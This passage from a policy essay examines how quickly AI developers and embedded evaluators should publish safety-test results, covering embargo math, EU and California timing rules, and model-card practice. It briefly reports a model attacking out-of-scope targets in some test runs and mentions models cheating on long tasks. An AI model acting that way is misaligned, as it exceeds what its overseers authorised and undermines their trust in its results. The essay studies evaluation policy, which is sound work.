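- At the highest level, where METR is the only evaluator so far, Anthropic has given up the right to block publication. It can require cuts only in narrow categories, including customer data, privileged legal communications and details of a model's architecture.

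If METR thinks Anthropic has cut too much, it can say so publicly without revealing what was removed. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR's other staff can't see the team's work, even if they work with Anthropic on different projects. On paper, these terms are much better than those METR had for GPT-5.6 Sol, when it relied on an informal understanding with OpenAI.

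Neither Clubic nor UA.News mentions a deadline or any link between METR's reports and a model's release. METR is free to publish a warning before a launch but apparently has no duty to do so. Its earlier work suggests that broad assessments take time. METR's Frontier Risk Report is dated 19 May 2026, about seven weeks after the end of the February-to-March exercise it appears to have come from.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators check a developer's specific safety claims and publicly report whether they are true. This could also let evaluators start before release. If Anthropic plans to claim at launch that its monitoring covers all internal use, an embedded team could start checking that claim months earlier, while the model is still in training.

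OpenAI has published principles for outside assessments but doesn't appear to have announced that any embedded evaluators have started work. Anthropic acknowledges that the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding aren't settled, according to Tom's Guide.

### Is it worth waiting for better results?

Evaluators have good reasons to want more time. Rare behaviour takes many runs to find. Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 2 of 500 samples after AISI had clarified the rules. If the true rate is 0.4%, the chance of seeing no attacks in n independent runs is

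(1 − 0.004)^n

An evaluator with time for only 50 runs would have an 82% chance of missing the behaviour. With 500 runs, the chance falls to about 13%.

Testing models on long tasks also takes time. Evaluators can run copies of a test in parallel, but this doesn't shorten a 42.6-hour run, and someone then has to read the transcripts to find out whether the model solved the task or cheated. AISI has also found that limiting an agent's computing power changes how capable it appears, so a quick test with little computing power may make a dangerous model look safe.

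Evaluators can still publish before they have finished. METR published three incompatible estimates for Sol and explained why it trusted none of them, which was more useful than publishing nothing. Journalists may well put a preliminary number in a headline without its caveats, and a false alarm could damage an evaluator's reputation and its access to the next model. A false reassurance is worse, because customers may rely on it and few people will notice the correction.

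Evaluators could reduce both dangers by writing their own one-page summary for launch day. It would list the version tested, the test dates, which safeguards were off, the number of runs, the main result and the previous model's result on the same measure. The full report could follow when the work was done. Before testing starts, the developer would have to agree to this plan and to a fixed time for its review.

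OpenAI's summary already contained most of this for Astra. If AISI had its rate for GPT-5.6 Sol by 3 September, including it would have let readers see that the problem was getting worse.

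## How long a delay is acceptable?

A developer has little excuse for holding back its conclusion about a model's risk, or the main results behind that conclusion, once outsiders can use the model, because it needed both to approve the launch. The full evidence can often wait a few weeks. Some details, such as how to exploit a software flaw that nobody has fixed yet, should wait longer or stay private. Nobody has measured the harm from late reports well enough to calculate an exact limit, but the acceptable delay depends heavily on the kind of release.

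### Why developers publish later

The final version of a model may not exist until shortly before launch. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), a model can change significantly in the 20 business days before its release. Results from earlier tests may therefore not apply to the released version, but if a lab waits to test the final version, the results may not be ready by launch.

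The developer can still publish the results it used to approve the launch, say which checkpoint they came from, and rerun the quick tests on the final version, leaving the long tests for later. If the safety team has had no time to interpret the results, that is a reason to postpone the launch rather than release the model and delay the report. McCaslin and colleagues want developers to disclose how long their teams had to consider the results before deployment, preferably as a rough number of days, which would make it easier to spot when a team had too little time.

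A thorough report also takes time to write. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) has some evidence that developers' evaluations of their own models tend to be more comprehensive when published after release. Its dataset includes 1,302 such evaluations published at release and 191 (13%) published afterwards. But its example is GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released with no report, so any later report would have been more comprehensive. The fairness results for that model took a year and a half to appear, far too late for most customers deciding whether to use it. Developers that need time for a full report have a good reason to publish a short one first.

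Details that help attackers are the best reason for delay. If a test shows that a model can break into a widely used program through an unknown flaw, publishing the method before the vendor fixes the flaw would be reckless. The delay still has to achieve something, though. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models when a developer should release a powerful model, not when it should publish test results, but part of the reasoning carries over. Giving defenders a head start works only if they have their protection in place before attackers get the same capability some other way, and before the secret comes out on schedule. If defenders and attackers each have a constant chance per day of succeeding, the probability of a useful head start is

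μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the defenders' daily rate, λ is the attackers' and τ is the length of the embargo in days.

Suppose that defenders take 30 days on average to fix a flaw and attackers take 90 days on average to find it themselves (both numbers are invented). If nobody leaks the flaw, a 45-day embargo gives defenders a 65% chance of fixing it before attackers find it or the embargo ends. Doubling the embargo to 90 days raises that chance only to 74%, and no embargo can raise it above 75%, because attackers sometimes find the flaw first. A long embargo therefore adds little protection over a moderate one. Either embargo needs to cover only the method of attack, so OpenAI could announce that Astra had reached the "Critical" cyber threshold without explaining how to carry out an attack.

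Published test questions lose their value because later models may see the answers in training. Publishing them three weeks after launch instead of on launch day doesn't prevent this. The developer should publish the scores but keep the questions private for as long as it uses the test.

Reuel and colleagues mention two ways to make private tests easier to trust. One is a canary, a unique string of text in the test file. Developers can use it to filter the file out of their training data, and a model that can reproduce the string has probably seen the test. The other is a cryptographic commitment, in which the evaluator publishes a code computed from the file and can later use it to prove to an auditor that the questions haven't changed.

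Competitors may learn from early results how capable an unreleased model is, when it might come out and perhaps how the developer trained it. Most of this stops mattering at launch, when competitors can test the model themselves. Training methods may stay valuable for longer, but a developer can leave them out and still publish on time. Anthropic, for example, says in version 3.4 of its policy that it will redact its risk reports to protect sensitive details about its training methods and the organisations it works with.

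### A detail or the conclusion?

Each of these reasons can justify withholding something, but usually not the conclusion about the risk.

| Reason for waiting | What the developer can reasonably withhold | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| The final checkpoint comes late | Results of long tests on that checkpoint | Until the tests finish |
| A fuller report takes time | Detailed methods, sample transcripts and discussion | Until a date set in advance |
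| Details may help attackers | The flaw and how to exploit it | Until there is a fix, with an outer limit |
| Test questions lose their value | The questions and answers | Until the evaluator retires the test |
| Competitors may benefit | Training methods, and capabilities before launch | Possibly for good for the methods, until launch for the capabilities |

Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* proposes that a company publish a policy limiting redactions in its risk reports to key intellectual property with little bearing on risk and, possibly, very dangerous information. The report would flag any redaction that hid something readers needed to judge the risk. Publicly named outsiders with no conflict of interest would check the redactions and comment on whether they removed key evidence.

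Anthropic's policy has a weaker version of this check. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that an outside party has to review the report only if the model is "highly capable" and Anthropic itself considers the report "significantly redacted". They call the first condition a very high bar.

It isn't always obvious whether a result is a detail or part of the conclusion. Meta's launch posts for Muse Spark didn't mention that the model was rated "high risk" without safeguards, though Meta could have said so in a sentence without helping anyone build a weapon. A result belongs with the conclusion if knowing it would change a reasonable reader's view of the risk, as it would have here.

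Occasionally, publishing even a test's conclusion is dangerous, because news of a powerful unreleased model may attract thieves. In that case, it may be better for the lab to tell only a government. This excuse for delay is much weaker after release, because anyone with bad intentions can find out what the model does by using it.

### Five timing rules

Developers could publish before release, at release, after a short grace period, within 30 days, or on a regular schedule.

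| Rule | Who uses or proposes something like it | Cost to the developer | Cost to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release, with time for comment | annawang, as a wait before internal use | Slower launches and early disclosure to competitors | Later access to a useful model, and results that may not match the final version |
| At release | California's SB 53, and OpenAI in its governance framework | Pressure to finish testing and writing together | No chance to object beforehand, and possibly a hurried report |
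| A short grace period | The EU's code of practice, up to 15 business days | An interim report as well as a full one | Up to three weeks of use without the full evidence |
| 30 days | Anthropic, for some internal models | Little, if the clock starts late | At least a month of possible exposure |
| Periodic reports | Anthropic, every three to six months | A large report several times a year | A long wait for models that come out between reports |

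Only a rule requiring publication before release lets outsiders object while the developer can still cancel the release, but hardly anyone appears to propose a public comment period. The wait of 10 to 90 days that annawang proposes would give the developer time for safety testing, but wouldn't require it to publish anything. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of its code of practice on severe risks, requires a company to have confirmed its safety framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market, but this deadline applies to the company's general policy, not to a model's test results.

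A week might be enough time for outsiders to find a worrying paragraph, but not to do a systematic review. A comment period would also be useless if nobody had to respond to the comments.

Publication at release is easier to enforce than publication after a delay. The developer can't excuse a missing report by saying it is nearly ready, because the model isn't supposed to be available without it. The drawback is the pressure to rush the tests.

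The European rule reduces this pressure. The Commission says the extra 15 business days are meant to "facilitate the placing on the market of a model". But the required interim report goes to officials and can leave out the test results, so the rule would need changes before it could protect the public.

A 30-day rule is harder to defend for public releases, and Anthropic doesn't use one for them. Its rule applies to some models that only its staff use, where the public has less need for immediate results, though the 30-day period can start late even for those models.

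Periodic reports have the opposite strengths from system cards. Williams and Freund value Anthropic's because they cover internal models and explain why the company decided to proceed, but point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and decides what to redact. In a footnote to its policy, Anthropic suggests that a developer might write one analysis for a broad category of models instead of a new one for each release. This saves work and makes sense for a minor update.

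Periodic reports are a useful addition to launch reports, but on their own they would be too slow for a model that changes the risk. If reports come out every six months and releases fall at random between them, the average wait is three months and the longest is six. Anthropic avoids the worst of these delays by requiring a separate discussion when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model.

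### A calculation with invented numbers

It should be possible, at least in principle, to work out whether a late report does more harm than a late launch. The expected avoidable harm during the gap is

p × h × d

where p is the chance that publication would change someone's conduct, h is the harm this would avoid per day, and d is the delay in days. Holding the release until the report is ready avoids that harm, but costs c × d, where c is the net value lost per day, including revenue and benefits to users.

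Suppose a lab needs 21 more days to finish its report, and delaying the release would cost $1 million a day, or $21 million in total. The table shows the expected avoidable harm if the lab releases the model now and publishes the report in 21 days. All the numbers are invented.

| Chance that publication changes someone's conduct | If this avoids $200,000 of harm a day | If this avoids $20 million of harm a day |
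|---|---|---|
| 1% | $42,000 | $4.2 million |
| 10% | $420,000 | $42 million |
| 50% | $2.1 million | $210 million |

Holding the release is worth it only in the two cases where the expected harm exceeds $21 million. The harm avoided per day matters most. At $200,000 a day, holding the model would cost five times as much as it saves, even if publication were certain to change someone's conduct. The chance of changing anyone's conduct matters only once the daily harm is larger than the daily cost of holding.

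The length of the delay doesn't affect the decision. It multiplies both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so the lab should hold the model whenever p × h is greater than c, whether the report needs 3 days or 30. The calculation therefore can't set a maximum delay. Length would matter if the daily harm changed over time. If most customers choose a model in its first week, for example, a report in the second week comes too late to help most of them. If use grows quickly, each extra day without the report does more harm than the last.

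None of the inputs is well measured. Estimating p would require knowing how often readers act differently because of a system card. Anthropic's reversal over Fable 5 shows that this happens, but nobody knows how many cards have changed nothing. For h, no one has traced a serious harm to a late report, and the possible harms range from a poor purchasing decision to a mass-casualty attack. A developer can estimate its lost revenue, but it has a reason to exaggerate, and some of that revenue would be delayed rather than lost. The benefits that users lose are harder to estimate. Even d is a guess at launch if the developer hasn't set a date for publishing the report.

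Commey's model has a similar weakness, which the paper makes clear. Commey tested 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs within each of three sets of ranges, and how often each release policy performed best depended strongly on which set was used. Anyone who uses such a model to defend a particular delay should show how much the inputs can change before the answer changes.

Developers also have different incentives from the public. In Commey's model, a private lab counts its full profit but only the share of the harm it bears itself. In the table's case with $42 million of avoidable harm, a lab that would bear 5% of the harm counts only $2.1 million. It would still launch even if only half of the $21 million cost of holding fell on it, although holding would be better for society as a whole. This is a reason not to leave the timing entirely to the developer, even if its estimates are honest.

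A cheaper option for the lab in the example is to release the model on time with a short report, which might take $50,000 of staff time and avoid half the harm. Where the total avoidable harm is $420,000, the report would prevent $210,000 of it. In the lowest-harm case it would prevent only $21,000, less than it cost. But a short report is worth its cost in far more cases than holding the release is. It is also the better alternative to compare with most late reports, since the developer usually has the main results by launch.

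### How the release changes the answer

For a large developer's new frontier model, these limits seem reasonable. They are judgements, and the calculation can't settle them.

| Kind of release | Conclusion and main results | Full evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Before release | By release |
| A hosted model that the developer can withdraw | By launch | Within about three weeks |
| Trusted partners only | To the partners before they start using it, and to the public at about the same time | To the partners at once, to the public within several weeks |
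| Urgent security release | By release, even if very brief | After the fixes, with an outer limit |

A developer can't recall copies of open weights, so the harm from a delayed report can continue long after the report comes out. Multiplying the daily harm by the days of delay understates the total. Commey's model therefore includes a separate one-time term for the harm that continues after the report.

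Holding back open weights also has a downside. Commey's main point is that well-funded attackers may get a similar model some other way before ordinary defenders can. Commey's baseline assumes that attackers take about 1.05 years on average to get one and defenders about 1.43. If the waits are anything like that long, an extra three weeks to finish a safety report makes little difference to defenders.

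In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in January 2026. They found that 498 had a model card and 376 had what they call safety-specific fields. The 376 may be too high, because they searched the cards for keywords, including common ones like "capabilities" and "availability". They found no meaningful link between a model's popularity and its amount of safety-related documentation, so user demand apparently isn't enough to make developers write it.

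Their proposed safety card describes the model "at release time". It covers:

- which earlier models it came from, and whether other models generated its training data or feedback
- how the developer trained it to behave safely
- how it responded to harmful requests, including indirect requests and repeated attempts to get around its refusals
- how easily someone could remove its safeguards by training it further
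- its known failures and what the developer didn't test
- the version of the card, its release date and its last update

The results apply only to that release and checkpoint, and anyone who modifies the model is supposed to test it again. For almost every item on the list, the developer has the answer by release or knows that it doesn't, so there is little reason to publish the card later. The template makes benchmark scores optional, which is reasonable for a small model, but for a model near the frontier, readers also need the dangerous-capability results.

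Chae and colleagues consider the objection that mandatory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often burden companies without informing anybody. They reply that most readers of a model card are developers with the skills to use it. This is a fair reply, though it doesn't help the people those developers' products might harm. Chae and colleagues also accept that model developers may report selectively, and suggest audits and checks by the sites that host the models.

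The card is a voluntary template, and the paper doesn't propose a legal deadline for publishing it. California's law sets the clearest deadline, but the paper notes that it doesn't apply to most open-weight models, because only a few models, all closed, are known or expected to exceed its computing threshold. Yet a late report is hardest to defend when the model is open-weight.

For hosted models, a few weeks' wait for the full evidence is tolerable because the developer can still fix or withdraw the model. Readers still need the conclusion and main results at launch so that they can criticise them during those weeks, when criticism is most useful.

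When a developer releases a model only to trusted partners, it can brief them privately, and each partner can decide whether to accept the risk. The daily harm is probably lower because there are fewer users. But if the partners maintain software that millions of people rely on, the number of users can understate how many people are exposed, and those people haven't agreed to the risk. California's deadline also applies when partners use a covered model for their own purposes, so a large developer can't choose to tell the public later.

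**Urgent security releases.** Holding a model back can be the more dangerous choice when attackers are already exploiting flaws it can find. Each day without the model leaves defenders exposed, and c in the calculation could be larger than p × h. The developer should then release the model to defenders with whatever conclusion it can support, even if that is one page saying that several tests are unfinished. It can keep the flaws private until vendors fix them, but it should set a deadline for publishing them, because a long embargo adds little protection and vendors may otherwise never fix the flaws.

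Developers could easily abuse the label "urgent". A developer that uses it should be able to name the threat and explain why defenders need this model now. If the developer also opens the model to ordinary customers at the same time, urgency no longer justifies the delay for the whole release.

### A short report at launch, and the rest by a fixed date

For most hosted models, the best compromise is to publish in two stages. On launch day, the developer publishes a few pages with its judgement of the risk, the main results, the exact version tested, the known gaps and the date when the full report will follow.

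The launch report has to be short enough for the lab to finish on time and for customers to read. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the policy, says that Anthropic's first risk report ran to 104 pages. The commentary also suggests a section called "Risks Not Considered", in which the company would explain why it left out certain risks, sometimes in only a sentence or two. Such a section would suit a launch report because it takes little time to write and readers can't easily tell what is missing without it.

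The EU already uses staged reports for serious incidents. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a company must send an initial report within 2 to 15 days of learning that its model was involved, depending on the kind of harm. For example, it has 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach. It must then send an update at least every 4 weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. If some information isn't available yet, the company must say so in the report.

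The incident reports go to officials, not the public, and a model launch is easier to plan for than an accident. But the system shows that regulators can get both a fast report and a complete one. It also handles missing information sensibly, by requiring the company to report anyway and say what is missing.

Two-stage publication would be easy to abuse. A developer could put the good results in the short report and leave the bad ones for later, when fewer journalists are paying attention. Meta's launch posts for Muse Spark had some of this effect, whether or not the company intended it. A developer could also publish the full report very late, as OpenAI did with its system card for GPT-4o.

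A fixed deadline would deal with the second problem. Fifteen business days is a sensible starting point, because the EU already allows that much and Meta took about as long to publish a report of more than 150 pages. No measurement shows that 15 is better than 10 or 20. It matters more that the developer commits to a number before it knows whether the results are embarrassing. A large developer could write the deadline into its safety framework, where missing it might lead to a penalty under California's law. That law would still require the launch report to summarize the catastrophic risk assessments and their results.

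Selective reporting needs a different remedy. The launch report could list every safety test that the developer planned under its framework, with a result or the words "not finished" beside each one. It should also include results from tests run with safeguards removed, and any important result that was worse than the previous model's. This would prevent a developer from quietly dropping a test after seeing the score, though the developer could still leave a test out of its plans.

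A public change log would help readers follow edits to the reports. Each entry would give the date, what changed and why, and earlier versions would stay online. If the full report contradicted the short one, readers could see whether the developer had found something new or had known it at launch. The developer could make this easier to check by publishing a cryptographic commitment to its complete results file on launch day. An auditor could later confirm that the file hadn't changed and compare it with what the public was told. If the developer had left a test out of the file, it would still take an employee or an outside evaluator with access to the company's records to find it.
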